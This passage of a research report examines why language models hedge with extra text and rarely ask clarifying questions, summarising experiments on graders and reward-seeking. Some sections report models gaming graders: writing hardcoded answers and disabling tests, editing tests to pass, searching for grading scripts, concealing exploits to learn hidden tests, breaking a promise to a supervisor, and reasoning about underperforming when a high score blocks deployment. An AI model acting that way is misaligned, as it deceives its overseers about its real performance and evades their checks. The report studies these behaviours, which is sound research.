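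In the main runs, the assistant's messages carry no penalty for the first 100 words and a penalty of one point per 100 words after that, so a 150-word message loses half a point. The user's messages carry no penalty up to 50 words. The same penalty applies to answers and questions, which discourages long answers meant to cover several interpretations.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with simulated users, and a language model rated the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer. In the other, the user could correct a wrong answer and let the assistant try again. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the most generous word limits. The "ordinary prompt" told the model to reason briefly and then either ask or answer. The "uncertainty" method was a variant of REVOIR that valued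 questions only for how much they reduced uncertainty.

| Method | Questions, no corrections | Rating | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary prompt | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Uncertainty | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

REVOIR asked far fewer questions than the uncertainty method and got answers at least as good. It had no clear advantage over the ordinary prompt on this model, but on two larger models the ordinary prompt led to very few questions and clearly worse answers.

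REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when users could correct it, because a correction gives much the same information as a reply. In the Annie example, if the writer names only the 1982 actress and each correction takes r points off the score, the average score is 1 − 0.4r, because 40% of users need to make a correction. Asking first takes q points off for every user. If a correction is no more trouble than a reply, the lean answer therefore scores higher than asking, and at c = 0.05 it also beats covering all three films as long as r is below 0.25. This works only if the user can tell that the answer is about the wrong film, which is easier when the response mentions the year.

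The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulation in which an assistant makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With sample user profiles in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked roughly two questions per task. A policy that ADAPT's creators had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 43% to 44% and asked nearly ten. An assistant that always asked satisfied 51% to 52% and asked 22. The 59% comes from users whose own profiles were among the samples, so 56% is the fairer figure.

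REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how the assistant represented its beliefs. The best version estimated the probability of each preference separately and satisfied about half of the preferences even without sample profiles. Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask but tracked whole sets of preferences. Without sample profiles, it satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than ordinary prompts.

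### More reasoning, fewer questions

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at reasoning settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models, and the extra reasoning improved the answers only slightly and unevenly. They suggest the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

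That seems to count against the idea that models deliberately manage their uncertainty. But asking was not always the best strategy on this test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when it reasoned and then answered without asking anything, scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. Its answers were much longer than other models' and often covered several readings of the question. For "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" it listed the actors from four versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 named two actors and GPT-5.4-mini named one.

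The grader deducted nothing for length or for on-topic answers to other readings. In terms of the Annie example, c was close to zero, so asking a question could add little. The result shows that covering several readings worked well under this grading. It doesn't show that Gemini covered them for that reason, because its instructions did not describe how it would be graded.

### When the answer can name only one thing

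In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a game from shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets fit the description. The policy must name one object, so it cannot cover several possibilities in its answer. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and each clarifying question subtracts 0.1, with a limit of three questions.

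A policy that names the right object with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average. If one question would settle the matter, asking scores 0.9 after the penalty for asking, so the policy should ask whenever p is below 0.95. With two equally likely jackets, for example, guessing averages zero, so asking is better. The policy can't hedge here, so it can only guess or ask.

| Policy | Average reward | Ideal play, two questions needed | Ideal play, three or more needed |
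|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 0.486 | 2% | 2% |
| Never asks | 0.584 | – | – |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

"Ideal play" means naming the right object after as many questions as an ideal player would need. All the policies used the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt for the default behaviour contained only a statement that the model was a shopping assistant, the dialogue and a list of candidate objects. With this prompt, the model asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous cases but asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none. Most of its questions were offers to put something in the cart or help with something else. The model had not been told the rules, and it would have scored higher by never asking.

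The imitation policy learned from examples of ideal play, and both reinforcement-learning methods started from it. GRPO, the common algorithm described earlier, made the policy slightly worse on average. GRPO gives each conversation a single score and applies it to every turn, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. In one of five runs, the policy mostly stopped asking second questions.

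Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question or answer. The imitation model drafts both at each turn, and a small added component learns to predict which will lead to the higher final reward. The component receives a running list of the objects that the customer's replies haven't ruled out. In over 99% of its decisions, it asked if more than one object remained and answered otherwise.

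The policy could recognise ambiguity in this game just by checking whether the list it was given had more than one candidate. BACE also barely improved on imitation overall. Still, a model that asks badly by default can learn to ask at the right times when its answer has to be specific and its score depends on how the conversation ends.

### Why models seldom ask

In Su and Cardie's experiments, models flagged many questions as ambiguous but hardly ever asked the user to clarify. A likely reason is that most training scores a single reply. "Which film do you mean?" doesn't name an actress, so a grader that checks for the right name gives it zero. Naming all three actresses scores 0.90 when c is 0.05, and even a guess at the least likely film averages 0.10. The clarifying question is useful because it leads to a better answer later, but this grader doesn't score that answer.

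Human raters are in a similar position. They read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next turn, so they have to imagine how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a useful question.

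*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a user who wants code to split a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first reply. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. When the researchers simulated two or three more turns and scored the whole conversation, the second reply scored much higher. This is a single example, but it shows how a grader can favour unrequested additions over a question that would have made them unnecessary.

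### Training on later turns

Zhang and colleagues changed how preference labels were assigned. They took search questions for which several people had recorded answers and treated each distinct answer as belonging to a different user. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, a language model playing each user replied, the assistant then answered, and the researchers checked whether that user wanted this answer. They labeled the assistant's response that satisfied the most users as preferred. If a clarifying question and a direct answer satisfied equally many users, the direct answer was preferred, which discouraged needless questions.

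With Llama 3 as the starting model, answering directly gave an F1 score of 24.8%. A version trained on examples of clarifying questions reached 31.5%. Training that version further against an ordinary reward model, which scored only the question, gave 30.9%, while training it further on the simulated outcomes gave 36.5%. Two other starting models also did best with simulated outcomes.

Resolving ambiguity can't explain the whole gain, because the F1 score also rose on questions with only one recorded answer, from 31.2% to 42.9%. The simulated user knew the target answer, and although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies may still have given hints. When they trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The assistant also had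 to give one answer or ask one question, so the experiment did not compare asking with giving several possible answers.

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to longer conversations. For each reply, they simulated the next few turns several times with a language model playing the user, and gave the reply the average score of the resulting conversations. They scored each conversation on task success and how engaging it was, and deducted up to one point for length.

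On a separate test of questions about a passage, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% before training and 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the unambiguous questions, up from 10%. In simulated work on documents, code and mathematics, it wrote 18% to 30% less text per conversation than before training. Asking early may have helped it avoid writing unwanted material, but the length penalty alone could have caused much of the drop.

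### What questions cost people

The penalty q depends on how people react to being asked. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the model trained on later turns finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the untrained model, and gave higher ratings. The slowest group used the untrained model with an instruction to ask questions, and one member complained that it kept repeating questions. Even the trained model annoyed someone by asking for information they had already given.

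A newer experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that people hardly mind good questions. Its 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort. As a group, they were more satisfied than the other half, felt better understood, and asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes.

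But people who had answered questions also checked the responses less. In two of every three responses, the researchers had planted an error that broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and follow the answer, but recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct ones, 76% compared with 61%.

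People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision it had asked about than in other parts. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of the exchange or because people saw their own preferences in the response, since the two always occurred together.

If one response in ten contained such an error, the extra acceptance would let through about 1.3 more flawed responses in every hundred. q should include this increase, but a grader that relies on users' satisfaction would leave it out.

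### Asking the user and asking the grader

A user's answer to a clarifying question helps with uncertainty about the grader only to the extent that the grader rewards what the user wants. A user can say which film they mean, but usually can't say what the grader will reward. The parent who asked about nursemaid's elbow could have told the model that an age range was enough, but that reply wouldn't have revealed that the rubric gave credit for the phrase "ligament laxity".

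In the experiments with simulated users, the user and the grader relied on the same information. Zhang and colleagues' user replied based on the same answer that the grader later checked, and REVOIR's user and judge worked from the same intended meaning. The assistant could therefore learn what the grader would credit by asking the user, which made questions more valuable than they would be under a separate rubric full of items it could not guess.

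In ordinary training, the policy cannot ask the grader a question. If it writes "Will you give points for a usage example?", the grader scores that question as the response. The fourth premise of the hedge argument therefore holds during training for uncertainty about the grader, even when a user would gladly have answered.

Agents with tools may have ways besides asking to find out what a grader wants. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents in one incident had tried to learn how they were being scored.

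Developers could also let the policy give up some points to see the rubric before it writes. In the ten-item example, a hedging writer would give up to 0.74 points when each item carried a penalty of 0.2. Seeing a real rubric may be worth more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tests, it raised an untrained policy's score by half of the available points, so a policy optimized only for score should accept a deduction of almost that size to see it.

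## Whether models act on beliefs about their graders

Training can produce hedging even in a model that has no concept of a grader. To find out whether a model is hedging now or only repeating what was rewarded in training, researchers have to look for beliefs about the grader and test whether changing them changes what the model writes.

### Reasoning about graders

In a post that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes out before it answers. They took this reasoning from several points in o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, and looked for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model is metagaming when it reasons about which hidden tests will later run on its code, but not when it checks the code against the user's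 requirements.

They used a language model to flag such reasoning, and found that it became more common over the course of training on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 had not trained on tests of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, because on a task that pressed the model to falsify log entries, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed.

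The model's reasoning about the evaluation also depended on incentives. In one version of a question-answering test, the prompt stated that a score above a threshold would stop the model's deployment, and in another, that a score below it would. This reasoning grew significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. If it were just a fixed verbal habit, it would probably have grown in both.

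Some of the model's reasoning shows uncertainty about grading that could lead it to hedge. When it could not complete a coding task, it considered whether there "could be hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects". On the log task, it speculated that the grader might check for certain keywords. A writer who believes this has a reason to include more words that might count. However, none of the excerpts in the post shows the model adding material in case a grader checks for it.

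Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes the model guessing at a whole rubric. In a simulated pharmacy, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. It reasoned that the test probably checked whether it noticed the danger, alerted someone and avoided making clinical decisions itself. It concluded that it should raise the alarm but not act on the prescription. Guessing the criteria therefore gave it a reason to leave something out as well as to include something.

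A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what causes its behaviour. On one of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned about more and more things that might earn reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples on the log task, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task. OpenAI could not tell whether, on the log task, the model had stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down.

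Explicit metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled model turns from ChatGPT. Over-inclusion is far more common, so if beliefs about graders cause much of it, they mostly do so without appearing in the model's reasoning.

### Implanting opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training models on invented documents.

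Suppose the behaviour of interest is a choice between two ways of building a list in Python: a compact expression called a comprehension, or an ordinary loop. The researchers generated news articles, memos and academic papers from a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their measure is

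gap = rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − rate if the grader prefers loops

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users rather than the grader has a negative gap, and one that writes from habit has a gap near zero.

Giving users the opposite preference to the grader's is essential because, in early trials that stated only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model told only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to please users.

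The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes further precautions. The researchers conveyed each party's preference through about 4,600 documents, which described what the party rewards but never showed a model complying, because a model might simply imitate the example. They also tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's existing lean.

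They then measured two open models and a modified version of each. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the modified versions on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. The table shows the average gap in the choice between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Original | After learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

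The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. If the first altered model had learned only to edit tests, its choice between loops and comprehensions should not have become so much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference.

The researchers also tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capability training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

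The effect extended beyond style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

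This is good evidence that some models act on beliefs about graders, but not that all models do so to a similar degree. The original Kimi K2.5 hardly responded, perhaps partly because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company. The evidence on how training changes the gap comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

The protection against inferred preferences is also incomplete. When the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the invented documents during the four main coding tests, they mentioned the grader's preference and almost never anyone else's, though they could usually recall both when asked directly. A model that recalls only the grader's preference while working may still assume that users share it, so part of the gap could reflect which preference the model recalls rather than whom it is trying to please.

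### A version that would measure over-inclusion

The experiments did not measure over-inclusion. Double quotation marks take up no more room than single ones, and a comprehension replaces a loop. Of the three features, defensive error handling is the closest to over-inclusion. Defensive code catches an error and returns a fallback value, while the alternative in the experiments stops as soon as something goes wrong. That alternative can also require extra lines, so a shift towards defensive code doesn't establish that the programs contained more than the user needed.

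The invented documents also left the model little to be uncertain about, because they described a grader with one clear preference. A model that follows a preference it knows may not hedge when it can't tell what the grader wants.

To test whether a model over-includes as a hedge, researchers would have to vary how uncertain it is about what its grader wants. Suppose they fine-tune three copies of a model, each on a different set of documents about coding requests. In all three sets, users want neither a usage example nor a note on speed. The grader wants exactly one of the two, gives one point for it, and deducts 0.2 points for each extra included.

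| What graders want, according to the documents | Best response for the score | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| Always the usage example | Usage example | Same extras as in the other worlds |
| Always the note on speed | Note on speed | Same extras as in the other worlds |
| Half want one and half the other, and the prompt gives no clue | Both | Same extras as in the other worlds |

In the uncertain world, each extra adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points on average, so a writer trying to maximize its score includes both. In the other two worlds, the writer includes only the extra that earns the point. The grader wants exactly one extra in all three worlds, so a model that had only learned that graders like extra material would not write more in the uncertain one. If responses were longer in the uncertain world than in either of the others, the most likely cause would be uncertainty about the grader.

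Because users want neither extra in any of these worlds, a model that includes both is not hedging for their sake. Researchers could test for hedging on users' behalf by making the users' preferences uncertain instead, so that half want each extra while the grader ignores both. They would also need to ask the fine-tuned models what graders and users want, since a model that had not learned what the documents say would look like one acting from habit.

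### Caveats that depend on grader awareness

Anthropic came closer to measuring over-inclusion by changing a model's internal activity while it wrote. It chose coding tasks from training where it judged the model likely to exploit its grader. It then counted how often the model, in writing to the user, flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. In this report's terms, the first is a caveat and the other two are often padding.

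To find the activity associated with grading, the researchers compared the model's internal state after the words "The Assistant is writing code" with its state after versions that mentioned grading or exploiting a judge. While the model worked, they pushed its internal state away from the one those versions produced, gently enough to leave the quality of its output almost unchanged. All three behaviours became less common, and the reward for behaviour on these tasks fell. The code and the overall content of the solutions changed little.

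The result would be surprising if the surplus text were a fixed habit, so at least some of it seems to depend on the model representing that it is being graded. But two of the three comparison phrases mentioned exploiting a judge, and one of those also mentioned style. Pushing activity away from those phrases could have suppressed a showy style directly, without affecting any belief about grading. A model can also be aware of a grader without being uncertain about its criteria.

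Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three behaviours became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have mattered. A habit triggered by prompts that look like training tasks would fit this result, because it would depend on context but not on a belief about what the grader wants.

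Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's real coding work inside Anthropic. It grew over training, mainly in tasks where exploitation was likely, although Anthropic measured this growth on a somewhat different version of the model. Anthropic also measured grader awareness by searching the model's reasoning for references to guidelines that appeared nowhere in the task. This search flagged far fewer episodes than the methods based on internal activity, but it is the measure that comes closest to detecting a model filling in criteria it cannot see.

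### Habits or pursuit of the score

In August 2026, users and researchers argued online over how to reconcile such findings with everyday experience. One side pointed to stock phrases, which models keep using even when they can explain why the user dislikes them. A model trying to please the user, or to convince a judge that it had, would stop.

The same side noted that models which break rules to raise their test scores will discuss software design without searching for a hidden answer key. Perhaps models recognise when a situation looks graded and pursue the score only then.

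The other side answered that the experiments with implanted beliefs show models adapting to what they think the grader wants, and that models also exploit tests in ordinary programming work. Heavy users of coding agents complain of work that looks more successful than it is, particularly after long unsupervised runs. One described telling an agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and returning to find that it had disabled 15 as impossible and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the code.

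The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Those who emphasised habits accepted that models can adapt to the grader they believe they have in some settings, and their critics accepted that the behaviour varies with context. Long, unsupervised runs also differ from conversations in several ways, so the difference in behaviour may come from the lack of supervision rather than from a sense of being graded.

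The dispute adds one prediction about over-inclusion to those that separate habit from pursuit of the score. If models pursue the score only when they appear to be graded, they should add more surplus text when a request resembles a benchmark question than when the same request resembles a message from a colleague. Anthropic's results with rewritten prompts fit this prediction, but they would fit equally well if the prompt's appearance triggered a habit.

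One participant in the argument raised the possibility that uncertainty about the grader could make a model more helpful rather than more verbose. If training uses complex criteria and realistic requests, a model may find it too hard to guess what each grader checks, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. Under the inclusion rule, however, this works only if enough graders deduct points for clutter.

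### Telling the model the criteria

If models act on beliefs about their graders, stating the grading criteria in the prompt should change their behaviour. The evidence so far is mixed. Putting the rubric in the prompt tripled an untrained policy's medical score, but announcing heavy penalties for wrong answers did little to make models abstain. Describing the reader changed some models' caveats much more than others'.

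*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* directly tests whether models act on stated preferences. Models received short Python tasks with a note saying which style the grader rewards and which style another party prefers. They often ignored the note unless the prompt also told them to think explicitly about each party's preferences. With that instruction, early and late checkpoints of o3 both moved towards the grader's style. The gaps were 56 and 69 points when the note was in the user's message and contrasted the grader's preference with that of users.

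The results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the note. GPT-5.5 is a later model that had been through safety training. With the note in the user's message, its gaps were 40 points against users and 19 against OpenAI's leadership. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a subtle bug, the gaps became −5 and −9. One transcript contains reasoning about whether the grader's stated preference was a trap to test if the model would choose a good grade over OpenAI's wishes.

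A model that reads "the grader deducts points for length" may suspect an experiment and do what it thinks the experimenter hopes to see. This complicates the test proposed earlier, which reveals the grading criteria and includes a small penalty for extra text. A user who writes "keep it short" arouses less suspicion, but the instruction changes both what the user wants and what a grader would probably reward, so the response can't show which of the two the model is trying to satisfy.

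A model may also ignore a request for brevity because it is poor at following instructions. The late o3 checkpoint did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following that is unrelated to beliefs about graders. Surplus text written despite a request for brevity is therefore weaker evidence of a deep-seated habit than it seems. A fair comparison would measure how well the same model follows other instructions, such as a request to avoid a particular word.

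Developers also state general criteria in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic uses in training Claude. Models may learn from these documents what their developer wants without seeing them in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues did not include the Model Spec in their comparison, and acknowledge that it could influence models more strongly than the grader does. If so, a developer that wrote down a preference for fewer caveats might change a model's behaviour even while its graders kept rewarding caveats.

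### Code written for unseen tests

Hidden tests often decide whether a program passes, which gives a model a particularly clear reason to hedge. Suppose a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers and doesn't mention empty lists, missing values or entries that contain text. Suppose also that each of these cases has an independent 20% chance of appearing in the hidden tests, and that failing any test fails the task. A program that handles none of them has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of passing. One that handles all three always passes, assuming it is otherwise correct. Including all three checks therefore nearly doubles the chance of passing, even though the tests probably won't require any given one.

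The tests run the code but don't measure its length, so c is close to zero as long as the added lines work. A colleague who has to maintain the function may prefer the short version, especially if another part of the program already removes the awkward entries.

This hedge explains some kinds of surplus code much better than others. A fair hidden test won't call a feature that nobody requested, so adding one can't improve the chance of passing. Adding a check for a situation that can never arise doesn't help either. Rewriting files unrelated to the task is worse, because it can break tests that used to pass. If a model does any of these things, the cause is more likely to be habit or an additional grader, such as a language model that scores how thorough the code looks.

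Researchers could look for hedging by removing each added check in turn and recording whether the program then behaves differently on any valid input. If a model is hedging against hidden tests, most of its added checks should make a difference on some input. A model acting from habit should add many checks that make no difference on any. Line counts and edit size would not distinguish these cases.

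Existing measurements of defensive code provide only indirect evidence on this question. On short Python tasks, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit tests followed the grader's supposed preference on error handling much more than the original model did, as it had with comprehensions. So a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its use of defensive code. Defensive code isn't universal, though, since the Kimi models almost never wrote it on the task with the broken promise.

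In the clearest case of a model adding unneeded code for a grader, the model knew what the grader checked for. An o3 checkpoint found a file in its workspace, grader.py, that checked for an unrelated piece of text-processing code, and it inserted that code. A model that has read the criteria has no need to hedge, so when it adds something useless to the user, it is exploiting the grader.

Agents that can explore their surroundings often look for the grading criteria. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit this behaviour, o3 checkpoints with command line access searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the later checkpoint did so more often. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. An agent can't add a check for every case that a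 test might contain, so finding out which cases matter can be worth considerable effort.

An agent that has read the hidden tests no longer needs to cover cases they leave out, so its code may become shorter, which isn't necessarily good for the user. Someone who asks for a function to average numbers may well run it on an empty list, whether or not the tests include one. A model that doesn't know the tests has a reason to handle that case, but it may lose that reason once it reads them.
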